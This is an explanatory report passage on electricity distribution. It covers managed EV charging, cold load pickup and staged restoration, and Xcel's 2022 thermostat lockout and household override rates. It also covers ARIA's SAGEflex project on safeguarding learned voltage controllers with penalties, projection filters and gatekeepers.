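Few of the cars were near one another, so Bailey and colleagues assigned them to "virtual transformers" of ten cars each. Each day they gave every virtual transformer a random capacity between 12 and 24 kW and subtracted typical household demand. Any charging above the remaining capacity counted as a violation. The table shows the estimated effects.

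| | Time-of-use | Managed |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in peak hours | Down 70% | Down 66% |
| Violations in off-peak hours | Up 133% | Down 20% (not statistically significant) |
| Average maximum demand, compared with the control group | 24% higher | 17% lower |

The cheap rate moved charging out of the evening but concentrated it just after 10 p.m. Before the experiment, the time-of-use group's violations averaged 1.10 kWh per hour at peak times and 0.72 off-peak. The cheap rate raised the off-peak average by 0.96, to 1.68, so the night-time violations were larger than the evening ones they replaced.

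The estimates imply that about a third of the peak-hour violations remained under managed charging. The app allowed violations when it could not otherwise charge every car in time. Because the capacities were imaginary and deliberately tight, these figures are better for comparing the groups than for predicting how often real transformers would overload.

More cars left the managed group (20) than the time-of-use group (9), although nine of the 20 left because of a password fault that affected Teslas. When Bailey and colleagues assumed every car that left had gone back to charging like the control group, they found a slightly smaller reduction in peak-hour violations. Owners who stayed overrode the app in fewer than 1% of sessions.

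The app also had correct information about which cars shared a transformer, because the researchers assigned them, and a real operator may lack this. About a fifth of the Texas records described earlier were wrong, and an app relying on them could make cars take turns charging when they are not on the same transformer.

### Other evidence of cheap-rate peaks

*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how electric cars that charge in response to prices affect local networks. Six use field or meter data, and five of these, including the Alberta experiment, found new peaks. Samende and colleagues used charging data from 96 British households to simulate networks with a cheap rate from 11:30 p.m. to 5:30 a.m. Once more than 30% of homes had an electric car, the peak at around 1 a.m. exceeded the evening peak and was up to four times as high. Becker and colleagues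 analysed 42,089 smart meter profiles from Flanders and found that feeders with high-power car charging peak between 10 p.m. and 1 a.m. in winter.

The exception was a trial of public chargers in Utrecht, where Brinkel and colleagues cut the share of time that transformers were congested from 1.6% to 1.3%. Unlike a national price, their network fee depended on the load on each transformer, and they also limited how much charging could take place at the low price.

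Home batteries behave the same way. *The overlooked price feedback* (Hirth, 2026) cites a randomised British study of 708 installations in low-income households, by Lopez Garcia and colleagues. The cheapest rate ran from 2 to 5 a.m., and the homes' imports from the grid peaked at 2 a.m., about 40% above their old evening peak.

Hirth argues that most simulations nevertheless exaggerate the problem, because 34 of the 38 in the review of car charging treat wholesale prices as fixed. If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, they raise the price in that hour, which makes other hours more attractive and spreads the charging out. Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of them with price-responsive cars. Adjusted for the extra electricity the cars use, the local peak rose by 260% with fixed prices but by only 5% when prices responded to charging. Without the adjustment, the increase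 with responsive prices was about 25%.

This protection depends on such cars being as common nationally as they are on the street. If half the households on a street have them but the national fleet is only a quarter of the size that this share implies, the adjusted peak rises by 78%. Retailers must also correctly predict how their customers will respond, and Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that they do not do so today. A tariff with fixed cheap hours also cannot adjust to what happens on a given night.

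The feedback can also be unstable. If one hour is slightly cheaper, identical batteries all charge then. Once retailers expect this, that hour becomes the most expensive and the batteries switch to another. The 35 inverters that overcorrected the voltage together behaved similarly. A retailer avoids this by controlling the batteries directly instead of sending a price.

### Cold load pickup

Networks also rely on diversity among electric heaters, whose thermostats switch them on and off at different times. Suppose 1,000 homes each have a 3 kW heater that runs 30% of the time. Normally about 300 run at once and draw 0.9 MW. During a long power cut, every home cools below its thermostat setting, so when the power returns all 1,000 heaters switch on and draw 3 MW. Engineers call this cold load pickup. It can last from several minutes to several hours, according to *A Data-Driven Framework for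 Assessing Cold Load Pick-up Demand in Service Restoration* (2018).

A simple model shows how long the surge lasts. Let T be the indoor temperature, Tₒ the outdoor temperature and s the state of the heater, 1 when on and 0 when off. With time in hours,

dT/dt = (Tₒ + 50s − T) / 20

The 50 means that a heater running all the time would keep the home 50°C warmer than outdoors, and the 20 measures how slowly the home loses heat. If it is 5°C outside and the thermostat is set to 20°C, the heater has to run for 15/50 = 30% of the time. A four-hour power cut cools the home to 17.3°C, and the heater then runs without a break for 1.5 hours.

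Real homes differ in size and insulation. If their recovery times are spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5 hours, and each heater returns to running 30% of the time once its home is warm, the load falls as follows.

| Hours after power returns | Homes still warming up | Total load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 100% | 3.0 MW |
| 1 | 75% | 2.5 MW |
| 1.5 | 50% | 1.9 MW |
| 2 | 25% | 1.4 MW |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0.9 MW |

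In colder weather the surge is smaller relative to normal demand but lasts much longer. At −10°C the heaters normally run 60% of the time and draw 1.8 MW, so the 3 MW surge is only 1.7 times the usual load. But after a four-hour cut the average home needs 4.8 hours to recover, so a transformer that can tolerate an overload for an hour may overheat.

### Restorations in Texas and Indianapolis

In February 2021, a winter storm left Texas short of generation, and the grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off customers. Heating demand was unusually high because Texan buildings are poorly insulated and rely heavily on electric heating, as *Assessing the Potential for Building Sector Retrofits to Mitigate ERCOT Electricity Shortfalls* (2024) explains. At the worst point, 1.4 million of CenterPoint Energy's 2.6 million customers in and around Houston had no power.

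The first order to restore customers came at about 10 a.m. on 17 February, and there was enough generation for everyone by midnight. CenterPoint had reconnected 99.64% of affected customers by the next morning. However, more than 1,000 residential transformers failed as they came back online, according to T&D World's *Restoring Power and Replacing Transformers*, and each took about four hours to replace. The utility attributes the failures to the extra demand after the outage. These transformers could not carry the load of the few homes they served, even though overall supply was sufficient by then.

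The surge depends on which devices people own. In *Learning to Mitigate Post-Outage Load Surges*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 30,046 feeder outages in Indianapolis using meter readings from the 15 minutes after power returned. In one outage out of 20, heat pumps alone added more than 1.64 times the feeder's normal load where 25% of customers had them, and more than 2.91 times where 45% did. Many heat pumps have a backup resistance heater that switches on in severe cold and adds to the surge.

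Cars add to the surge, particularly in the evening, because all those waiting to charge start together. British chargers would spread this restart over ten minutes, because the random delay applies whenever charging is about to begin. Solar panels also add to the surge because their inverters wait before reconnecting, so the network has to supply the demand that the panels normally cover. Shi and colleagues estimated the solar effect from standard reconnection delays instead of measuring it.

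### Restoring feeders in stages

Operators limit the surge by reconnecting a few feeders at a time. Suppose a substation can supply 4 MW and serves two feeders like the one in the table. They normally draw 1.8 MW together, but they draw 6 MW if the operator reconnects both at once. The operator can instead reconnect one, wait 2.4 hours until its load has fallen to 1 MW, and then reconnect the other with the remaining 3 MW.

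During the wait, the homes on the second feeder continue to cool. Their outage lasts 6.4 hours instead of four, and the average home then takes 2.2 hours to recover instead of 1.5. The order of restoration therefore changes the surge that the operator is trying to manage. *Optimal Distribution System Restoration via Tractable Modeling of Decision-Dependent Interruption Cost* (2024) includes this dependence in its planning method.

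An operator has to predict each feeder's surge to choose the order in which to restore them. Oncor, the Texas utility, was testing a way to do this when *Massively Digitized Power Grid* (2022) appeared. Oncor's method uses a linear regression, based on data from 1,127 feeder breakers, to estimate the ratio of the peak load after an outage to the load before it. The inputs are the length of the outage, the temperatures before and after it, and the share of customers that are residential. Long outages in extreme cold are rare, so the regression has little data for the conditions in which Oncor would most need the prediction.

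Shi and colleagues simulated restoring power to Indianapolis after a citywide blackout in 2035, assuming 30% of customers have electric cars and 40% have heat pumps. When the operator restored 30% of the city's normal load within 15 minutes in the evening, the surge in demand exceeded the available capacity in 5.7% of simulations. Random restart times for chargers, brief thermostat reductions and faster solar reconnection cut this to 1.9%. With these measures, restoring 20% or less caused no failures. Because the simulations reuse past outages, they cannot rule out a larger surge than those outages would suggest.

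### What a model of many devices can prove

A verifier can calculate an upper limit on the heaters' combined load without simulating every heater. The table gives three such limits for the 1,000 heaters, each based on different assumptions.

| Quantity | Limit | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible load | 3 MW | The number of heaters and their ratings are correct |
| Load exceeded at most one time in a million | 1.15 MW | The heaters run independently, and the average is no more than 0.9 MW |
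| Extra energy used after a four-hour outage | 3.6 MWh | Heaters are as efficient as before, and nobody raises the thermostat |

The 1.15 MW figure comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If N independent quantities each lie between 0 and c, the probability that their sum exceeds its average by t or more is at most exp(−2t² / Nc²). With N = 1,000 and c = 3 kW, setting this bound to one in a million gives t = 249 kW.

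This bound is much lower than 3 MW, but it fails when something synchronises the heaters. If an outage or a shared signal makes them all run together 1% of the time, the load exceeds 1.15 MW at least 1% of the time, which is 10,000 times as often as the calculation allows. Years of data from normal operation would not reveal the error if they included no such event.

The energy limit holds because a cooler home loses less heat, so its heater never has to replace all the heat it would have supplied during the outage. The limit can fail for heat pumps with less efficient backup heaters. If a heat pump normally delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity and its backup heater delivers one, replacing the missing heat could take up to three times as much electricity as the heat pump would normally use to supply it.

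A random delay makes chargers start independently of one another, so a verifier can rely on the device instead of predicting people's behaviour. For the 10,000 chargers, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the chance of demand rising by more than 9 MW in any given minute is less than one in a million. The proof assumes that nobody cancels the delay and that each charger draws its own random number. If 5% of owners cancel the delay, their chargers all start immediately and demand jumps by 3.5 MW. If a manufacturer's software generates the random number from the time of day alone, all its chargers could choose the same delay and start together.

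A limit on the total load also does not limit the load on each phase. Without correct phase records, the controller that runs 38 of the 100 chargers at once could have 33 of them running on the same phase, which would then carry 231 kW instead of about 89 kW.

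## Colorado: thermostats, household override and what aggregated fleets deliver

Most programmes that let a utility turn down its customers' air conditioners also let households override the command, so the reduction in demand depends on how many households leave it in place on a hot afternoon. On 30 August 2022, the Colorado utility Xcel Energy prevented about 22,000 households from overriding its command by locking their thermostats for several hours.

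### The lockout

The households belonged to AC Rewards, a programme that paid customers $100 to enrol and $25 a year to let Xcel adjust their thermostats when demand was high. Xcel has 1.3 million electricity customers in Colorado, according to Boston 25 News, so the programme covered fewer than 2% of them.

Temperatures that day were in the 90s Fahrenheit (above 32°C), and a power plant had gone offline (KNSI, 2022). Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* includes an interview with Tony Talarico, a customer who tried to turn up the air conditioning and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C). Talarico had been able to override earlier messages like this. Other customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Xcel said it had never blocked overrides before in the programme's six years.

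The programme's terms for Minnesota, which Xcel Energy filed with a regulator in 2019, show how a contract could include such a lock. Customers could opt out of "voluntary events" at any time, but not "mandatory events". Xcel could call a mandatory event only during a level 2 alert, when a utility can no longer meet its customers' expected demand, and had to notify customers by email. In either kind of event, it could raise the thermostat setting by a fixed amount or switch the air conditioner off for part of the time, such as 15 minutes in every 30, a method that set no upper limit on the indoor temperature.

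Xcel said in its defence that customers had chosen to join and had agreed to give up some control. Talarico had not known that a lock was possible. A week later, Denver7 spoke to one customer who denied ever enrolling and another who had paid $99 for an engineer to inspect an air conditioner that had nothing wrong with it. The second customer had joined an older Xcel programme a decade earlier and was not in AC Rewards.

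Xcel already had evidence that customers misunderstood the programme. Its *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022) includes a study by the consultancy Guidehouse of the summer of 2020. Over half of 54 newly enrolled customers expected Xcel to change their thermostats by 2 to 3°F, when the actual change was 4°F. Many expected an email before each event, but Xcel had stopped sending them. In April 2022, four months before the lockout, Xcel promised to improve how it communicated about enrolment and events.

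After the lockout, Xcel again spoke of better communication but warned that it might call more events if the heat continued. On its current enrolment page, which covers Colorado and four other states, Xcel Energy tells customers they can "opt out of any event, any time". The page is marketing material rather than a contract, so it does not establish whether Xcel has given up mandatory events. During a hot spell on 7 August 2025, Xcel Energy (2025) publicly asked customers to set their thermostats to 78°F or higher from 3 to 10 p.m.

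### How often households override

The table compares override rates from four sources. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) cites the pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts. The Californian rate comes from *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021), which used records from 6,389 thermostats across North America. *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* analyses data that owners of Ecobee thermostats donated for research.

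| Programme | Evidence | Event | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worcester | Utility pilot | 3 hours | 10% |
| Worcester | Utility pilot | 8 hours | Up to 30% |
| Colorado, 2020 | 220 survey replies | 4 or 6 hours, 4°F warmer | 20% |
| California, 2019 | Thermostat records | Whole season | 14.8% |
| Ecobee data donors | Thermostat records | Various | 35% |

The Worcester pilot suggests that people tolerate short events better than long ones. People who override tend to do so early, and sooner if they are more uncomfortable. Using a model based on 27,764 thermostats, the 2019 paper finds that a 2°F override typically comes about 30 minutes after the setting changes, and an 8°F override after about 15 minutes.

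The Colorado rate is the least reliable because it assumes that customers who did not notice an event did not override it. Only 97 of the 220 noticed, and 44% of those said they had opted out. Some may have misremembered, since 13 of 83 customers surveyed on a day without an event said there had been one.

Published override rates may also be too low for a newly recruited fleet, because utilities remove customers who override often. Xcel's terms allow this, and Bourg, Godinez and colleagues describe it as routine in *Beyond Automation*. In their own California field tests, which covered 54 events at 63 homes between February 2023 and July 2025, the opt-out rate stayed steady as the weather got hotter. It was slightly higher on days when the thermostats cooled homes before an event, although utilities often assume that precooling prevents overrides. Some participants said the larger swing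 in temperature made them more aware of the heat.

In spring 2025, Bourg and colleagues sent thermostats a new command every hour to follow the price of electricity more closely. Participants received up to seven notifications per event, and no thermostat completed all the commands on any test day. The researchers blame notification fatigue. Telling people more about an event can therefore reduce their participation if every message interrupts them.

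Owners in the Alberta experiment overrode the app in fewer than 1% of sessions, perhaps because delaying a car's charging causes no immediate discomfort. An Arizona programme that often delays charging from 3 to 11 p.m. lets owners press "Charge Now" at any time, according to APS's *SmartCharge Interruptions Frequently Asked Questions*. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* (Blonz, Palmer and colleagues, 2025), a randomised study of air conditioning, suggests that automation responding to a fixed daily price also provokes few overrides.

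### The effect of effort, payment and notice

The strongest evidence on what makes households respond comes from *Take the Load Off* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2025). In a 17-month experiment in Canada, the researchers offered households money to use less electricity during three-hour events and compared three ways of responding.

| Group | Households | Who reduced demand | Reduction in household use |
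|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 177 | The utility, unless the household overrode it | 26.3% |
| Tech | 184 | The household, through an app | 4.8% |
| Manual | 242 | The household, by hand | 5.3% |

The utility controlled water heaters, electric heating and car chargers in the first group. The second group had the same equipment but had to press a button to use it, and did no better than households with no equipment. Most of the benefit of central control therefore came from making the reduction the default, which households could still override.

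Raising the payment for halving consumption from 3 to 6 Canadian dollars in some events had no significant effect. This is weak evidence on whether paying people would stop them overriding, because the higher rates applied only to reductions of at least 30%. A household that cut its use by 26%, the average under central control, earned one dollar in either kind of event. The experiment also did not compare different amounts of notice, since every household received a message 21 hours before an event and another two hours before.

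### Measuring what a fleet delivers

A meter cannot measure electricity that a household did not use, so an aggregator has to estimate what the household would have used without the event (the baseline) and subtract the metered consumption. A common method averages the household's consumption in the same hours of the previous ten comparable days.

This method is inaccurate when the weather changes. Suppose a home used 2 kW on recent afternoons and would have used 3 kW during a heatwave, but the event cuts its use to 2.2 kW. The true reduction is 0.8 kW, but the method shows an increase of 0.2 kW. Some programmes correct for heat by scaling the baseline to match consumption just before the event. If the thermostats are precooling homes then, the baseline becomes too high and the programme credits the fleet with reductions it did not make.

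Comparing participants with similar households outside the programme avoids both errors. Most of the Californian evaluations that Bourg and colleagues reviewed made this comparison, and the average reduction was 0.54 kW per participant. At that rate, Xcel's 22,000 households would have delivered about 12 MW. The reduction is largest in the first hour and then falls steeply. This would happen even without overrides, because an air conditioner starts running again once the home has warmed to the new setting.

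Among homes that completed the event, Bourg and colleagues measured an average demand reduction of 1.23 kW per home over two hours in summer 2024 and 0.68 kW over three hours in summer 2025. If 60% of enrolled homes had completed the 2024 events and the others had delivered nothing, the fleet would have averaged 0.74 kW per enrolled home. Some thermostats rejected commands because their owners had switched them off or set them to hold a fixed temperature, so an aggregator can lose part of its fleet before any household overrides an event.

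The reduction grew with outdoor temperature up to about 110°F (43°C) and then shrank, probably because air conditioners had to restart sooner to hold even the warmer setting. The turning point is uncertain because the tests included few homes and the baseline was unreliable on the hottest days. But a fleet that performs well on ordinary summer days may deliver less in the extreme heat that causes emergencies.

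Home batteries are easier to measure because they record their own output. According to Tesla's *Energy Support*, Xcel's battery programme can call up to 60 three-hour events a year, and each battery discharges until the event ends, its reserve level is reached or the owner opts out. Xcel Energy's *2022 Third Quarter Colorado DSM Roundtable Update* (2022) reports that an earlier pilot had 150 customers and had dispatched 64 events by autumn 2022, but a count of events does not show how much power the grid received. Calculating the additional power still requires a baseline for what each battery would have done without the event. If a battery would have supplied 2 kW to its own home anyway and discharges 5 kW during an event, the grid gains only 3 kW.

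### Why a larger fleet is not always more predictable

If each of N households overrides independently with probability p, the share that overrides has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / N). With 10,000 households and p = 20%, this is 0.4 percentage points, so an aggregator could predict the total very accurately.

If every pair of households has a correlation ρ between their decisions, the variance becomes

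p(1 − p) / N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.05, the standard deviation for 10,000 homes rises to about 9 percentage points.

| Homes | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 9.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 9.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 9.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 points | 8.9 points |

As N grows, the variance approaches ρp(1 − p) instead of zero. A fleet of 10,000 homes is then only as predictable as 20 independent ones, and adding another million homes of the same kind would hardly make it more predictable.

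A correlation as small as 0.05 between households' override decisions can come from conditions that affect them all. Suppose 17% of households override in nine events out of ten, and 47% override in the tenth because it falls at the end of a heatwave. The average override rate is then 20% and the correlation is about 0.05, even though households decide independently within each event.

If each home that complies delivers 1 kW, the fleet provides 8.3 MW in an ordinary event and 5.3 MW in a bad one. An aggregator that assumed that homes comply independently could use Hoeffding's inequality to promise 7.7 MW, with a calculated risk of falling short of less than one in a million, but it would fall short by 2.4 MW in one event out of ten. A programme with 15 events a summer, like Xcel's in 2020, has a 21% chance of a summer with no bad events, so a year of good results would not rule out the problem.

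There is some evidence for such shared causes. *Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 homes, finds that indoor and outdoor temperature, past overrides and exposure to past events influence overrides. In Colorado, satisfaction was lowest after events on consecutive days, and heatwaves make such runs of events more likely. The steady opt-out rate in the Californian tests is evidence against shared causes, but those tests covered only 63 homes. The correlation of 0.05 is therefore an illustration, and an aggregator would have to estimate its own from how much the override rate varies between events.

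An aggregator can reduce the uncertainty by including temperature and event length in its predictions. News stories are harder to predict. People shared Denver7's report on the lockout thousands of times, and such a story could prompt many households to override the next event or leave the programme. Combining fleets with different risks also helps. If two equally large fleets each have a standard deviation of 9 points and nothing affects both, their combined standard deviation is about 6.4 points. Air conditioners in one city would not achieve this, but adding water heaters or homes in another climate might.

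The Canadian experiment could not measure this kind of correlation well because each household had its own random schedule of events. That design gives a good estimate of the average reduction but does not show what happens when a whole fleet receives the same command during an emergency.

### The argument over removing the override

A thermostat lock removes uncertainty about household decisions when that uncertainty is most dangerous for the operator. If the operator cannot reduce demand in other ways, it may have to resort to rolling blackouts, which *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), written for Colorado's legislature, describes as an emergency strategy. A blackout would leave the affected homes without any cooling, including homes that never joined a programme. O'Connor also reports that Xcel projects a shortage of generating capacity and plans to cover part of it with demand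 response.

The benefit of a lock depends on how many households would otherwise have overridden. If the Californian average of 0.54 kW already reflects an override rate of 14.8%, full compliance would raise it to 0.63 kW, and locking 22,000 thermostats would add only about 2 MW. In the bad event described above, with 47% of households overriding, the lock would add about 6.5 MW. The case for a lock therefore rests mainly on rare events for which there is little data.

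The objections concern consent and health as well as comfort. A customer who ticked a box years earlier may not remember the emergency clause, and other people in the home may never have seen it. High indoor temperatures are most dangerous for old or ill people, and a lock prevents them from turning the temperature down when they notice symptoms. The locked setting of 79°F did not protect the households that reported 88°F, because a setting limits the indoor temperature only if the air conditioner can reach it.

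A lock may also reduce participation. Eight other utilities told Guidehouse that fear of losing control was the biggest barrier to enrolment. Before the lockout, about 4% of Xcel's participants left each year. Suppose a summer has 15 voluntary events and one emergency, and 20% of households override whenever they can. If only the emergency matters, a lock is worthwhile unless it drives away more than 20% of households. But if every event matters equally, losing 1.5% of households for the whole summer cancels the gain, because they are missing from all 16 events.

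Technology that stops households from overriding their thermostats is widely available. One of the two brands in the Californian tests lets an outside firm block overrides, although Bourg and colleagues did not use this feature. A verifier would need to check who can activate it and under what conditions.

A compromise would be to lock the thermostat only until the home reaches a stated temperature. Guidehouse had advised Xcel to consider a temperature threshold before the lockout. The thermostat could enforce this limit without a message from the utility. But in a severe heatwave, many homes would reach the threshold and restart their air conditioners at about the same time, so an operator could not count on the full reduction in demand for the whole event.

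## SAGEflex: an attempt at safeguarded AI for household devices

The inverters, chargers and thermostats in the earlier cases follow fixed rules or commands from a central system. Some researchers want neural networks to control such devices instead, because a central computer would struggle to calculate and send separate instructions to millions of homes. SAGEflex, an Oxford project, set out to give these learned controllers a safety guarantee. Its first result is a controller that usually keeps voltages close to their limits in simulation, but there is no proof that it always will.

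### Why ARIA chose the power grid

SAGEflex belongs to Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme's central idea is a gatekeeper, an AI system that checks the actions another AI proposes and allows only those it can prove safe. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gives grid balancing as an example, because balancing cost Britain £7 billion in 2022/3 and even a small improvement would save a lot. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) puts the annual cost at over £3 billion, which would still justify the choice.

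Dalrymple's original thesis for the programme lists what an early demonstration needs. The problem should come in a range of sizes, from trivial to beyond current methods, and have existing controllers to compare against. Solving it should be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the obstacle to automating it should be unreliability. Balancing a national grid fits this description.

The thesis also says that difficulty of measurement should not be one of the main obstacles. Transmission systems meet this condition, but British low-voltage networks do not, since an operator may be able to read the voltage at only half of homes or fewer. However, Dalrymple listed updating network models, for instance as people install solar panels, as a possible application. AI could then help repair the poor records that a guarantee would otherwise depend on.

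ARIA has since moved the programme away from the grid. It cancelled the strand of Dalrymple's plan that would have given one organisation £18 million to develop the machine learning. It then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as energy networks and shifted the applications strand towards cybersecurity. Eight cybersecurity projects now share £22 million. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few.

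ARIA says frontier AI advanced faster than it had projected, so it now expects more benefit from open tools that any AI system can use to write and check proofs. It published a revised thesis in May 2026. Nora Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple, who founded it, is technical adviser. ARIA still names grid balancing as a possible demonstration.

### What SAGEflex set out to do

SAGEflex ran from 27 February 2025 to 26 May 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page. It had three aims:

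- a series of test problems of increasing size and complexity
- a software platform for training and comparing controllers
- an extension of that platform to support ARIA's gatekeeper.

The controllers use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many controllers, called agents, learn together in a simulation that rewards good results. In the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, project lead Thomas Morstyn describes the lack of rigorous safeguarding as "the fundamental gap for industry adoption". PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* lists two main outputs, neither of which is a gatekeeper: GradMAP, a training method for household controllers, and a way for AI data centres to help stabilise the grid's frequency.

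ARIA also backed SAINTES, an energy project at the University of Exeter. Two of its listed leads, Pan and Qiu, are now at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. With others there and elsewhere, they built a simulator of five electricity markets. *PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study how learned agents bid. This work offers no safety guarantee, and it is unclear whether SAINTES funded it. In the simulated market for local flexibility, the distribution operator accepts only offers that keep voltages and line flows within limits. This check depends on the operator's network model, regardless of how the agents bid.

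### How GradMAP trains 1,000 controllers

Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026), in *GradMAP*, train a separate neural network for each home as follows.

1. Each home has one controllable device, which is a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. Every 15 minutes its neural network reads eight local values, including the time, the electricity price, the state of the device and the home's own voltage, and sets the device's power. The homes do not communicate.

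2. The software simulates batches of 500 days, using recorded demand, solar output, temperatures and prices, and random starting states for the devices. Uncertainty enters only through this variety of days.

3. For each time step, the software solves the full three-phase power-flow equations and records how far the worst voltage on the feeder is outside the range of 0.95 to 1.05 p.u.

4. It calculates how that violation would change if each home used slightly more or less power. Standard reinforcement learning has to discover this by trial and error, but GradMAP gets it from the equations.

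5. It adjusts the neural networks to reduce

   cost + λ × voltage violation + penalties for breaking device limits

   After each round of training, λ rises in proportion to the violation that remains, so voltage violations become more expensive.

6. The calculation in step 4 is slow, so the software uses each result for 80 small adjustments. A further penalty keeps the controllers' outputs close to the values for which the result was calculated.

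Step 4 uses implicit differentiation. The voltages v and the homes' power s satisfy an equation of the form v = Φ(v, s). A small change in power, ds, therefore changes the voltages by dv, where

(I − ∂Φ/∂v) dv = (∂Φ/∂s) ds

For the single home in the earlier fixed-point proof, where V = 230 − 0.4P / V, the formula gives a voltage drop of about 1.9 volts per extra kilowatt at 5 kW. GradMAP does the same calculation for the whole feeder at once.

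### What the tests found

The largest test had 1,000 homes on a standard 123-node feeder, and training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The table shows the highest voltage on each phase during one test day, with and without the voltage penalty in training.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voltage penalty | 1.081 | 1.049 | 1.086 | $4,452 |
| Voltage penalty | 1.058 | 1.055 | 1.060 | $4,724 |

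The penalty cut the worst violation from 0.036 to 0.0095 p.u., or from about 8 volts to 2 on a 230-volt supply, and raised the cost by 6%. With the penalty, all three phases exceeded the limit of 1.05 p.u., including phase 2, which had stayed within it without the penalty. One likely reason is that the penalty counts only the worst voltage at each time step, so a violation on phase 2 adds nothing to the penalty when another phase has a larger one.

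Over 31 test days, GradMAP cost about 12% less than a simple rule that left batteries idle, held heat pumps at their set temperature and ran generators at full power. Its voltage violations were among the lowest of the methods tested. It reached a given cost three to five times faster than a version that recalculated step 4 for every adjustment. IPPO, a standard method, failed to learn effectively with 1,000 homes, and the related MAPPO needed too much computation at that size. Zhou and colleagues also ran tests with 10 and 100 homes, so the work follows SAGEflex's plan for problems of increasing size.

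GradMAP's safety claim therefore rests on a training penalty and test results. The penalty applies to an average over simulated days, so a violation of 0.05 p.u. on one day in 500 counts no more than a violation of 0.0001 p.u. every day. All the test days were in January, so the tests left out the sunny, low-demand days when rooftop solar raises voltages most. The largest test used a 123-node medium-voltage feeder, so it did not cover the low-voltage cables in the street.

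The method needs a complete three-phase model of the feeder, including which phase each home is on. Zhou and colleagues assume that the aggregator or operator has one. They trained and tested the controllers on the same feeder model, so the results do not show how the controllers would behave on a feeder whose records are wrong.

Other penalty-based methods have also reduced violations without eliminating them. *Multi-agent reinforcement learning for the coordination of residential energy flexibility*, an Oxford thesis (Charbonnier, 2023), reports that learned cooperation between homes could make voltage violations 43% less likely than with no coordination, at some extra cost elsewhere.

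In *Safe Decentralized Operation of EV Virtual Power Plant with Limited Network Visibility*, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave each car-charging station data from only its own node and the adjacent ones. They report about 45% less voltage violation than rival learned controllers. That figure matches the reduction relative to the average of the three rivals, while the reduction relative to the best rival was 31%. The stations need little information while running, but they were trained using a simulation of the whole 33-node network.

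### Other ways to constrain a learned controller

A penalty influences what a controller learns but cannot stop it from sending an unsafe command. Three other approaches can block such a command or rule it out in advance.

| Approach | What it needs to know about the feeder |
|---|---|
| Projection: change an unsafe action to the nearest safe one | How each device affects each voltage, recent voltages and a bound on the model's error |
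| Offline verification: prove limits on the controller before use | The full network equations and the range of every input |
| Fallback: switch to a simpler controller when the check fails | A model good enough to show when to switch, and proof that the fallback is safe |

*HetGPS* (Wang, Nimalsiri and colleagues, 2026) applies projection to between 200 and 3,218 electric cars on models of an Australian network. Neural networks propose a charging rate for each car, and a linear model predicts the resulting voltages. If a predicted voltage is outside its limits, a filter searches for a small change to the charging commands that would bring it back within them. Another neural network sets how far the filter may change any one command, between 20 and 35% of the charger's rating.

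Voltages were outside their limits for 3.9 to 7.7% of home-hours without the filter and 0.5 to 3.4% with it, depending on the size of the network. On one representative day on the largest network, the filter cut violations from 3,431 home-hours to 436 when it used a fixed cap on its changes and to 354 when it used the learned cap, so the physical model provided most of the benefit.

Violations remain partly because the filter stops after ten rounds of corrections and cannot exceed its cap. A separate rule can also force a car to charge at full power so it is ready when its owner leaves. The filter also has no margin for model error, even though Wang and colleagues found that the linear model overstates the effect of charging on voltage. They scale the effect down to 31% when deciding whether to intervene, but not when calculating the correction.

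Overstating the effect is harmless while a voltage is within its limits, because the filter then restricts charging more than it needs to. But once a voltage is too low, the filter corrects it by too little. Suppose a home is 3 volts below its limit and the filter makes a change that should raise the voltage by 3 volts. If the true effect is 31% of the modelled one, the voltage rises by only 0.9 volts.

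A policy trained on one network also worked on larger ones, with violations of 0.57 to 0.75%. But Wang and colleagues rebuilt the electrical model for each new network, so they tested the policy on unfamiliar wiring but not with incorrect network records. They also treat the three phases as balanced, and say that a certified version would need a validated margin for model error.

The filter's benefit also depends on the controller it is paired with. In a separate comparison on the same Australian networks, policies from other training runs caused violations in less than 0.06% of home-hours without a filter. Retraining can therefore change the results more than adding a filter does, and a good test result for one trained policy is weak evidence about another.

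Some recent methods are designed for unbalanced networks. Hussain, Farrokhabadi and Zareipour (2026), in *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance*, control soft open points, electronic links that move power between feeders. Their projection keeps each link within its own operating constraints, and they derive probabilistic bounds on the safety of the whole method. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) uses estimates of how each action affects voltage to correct unsafe actions during training, so that the controller learns to avoid them.

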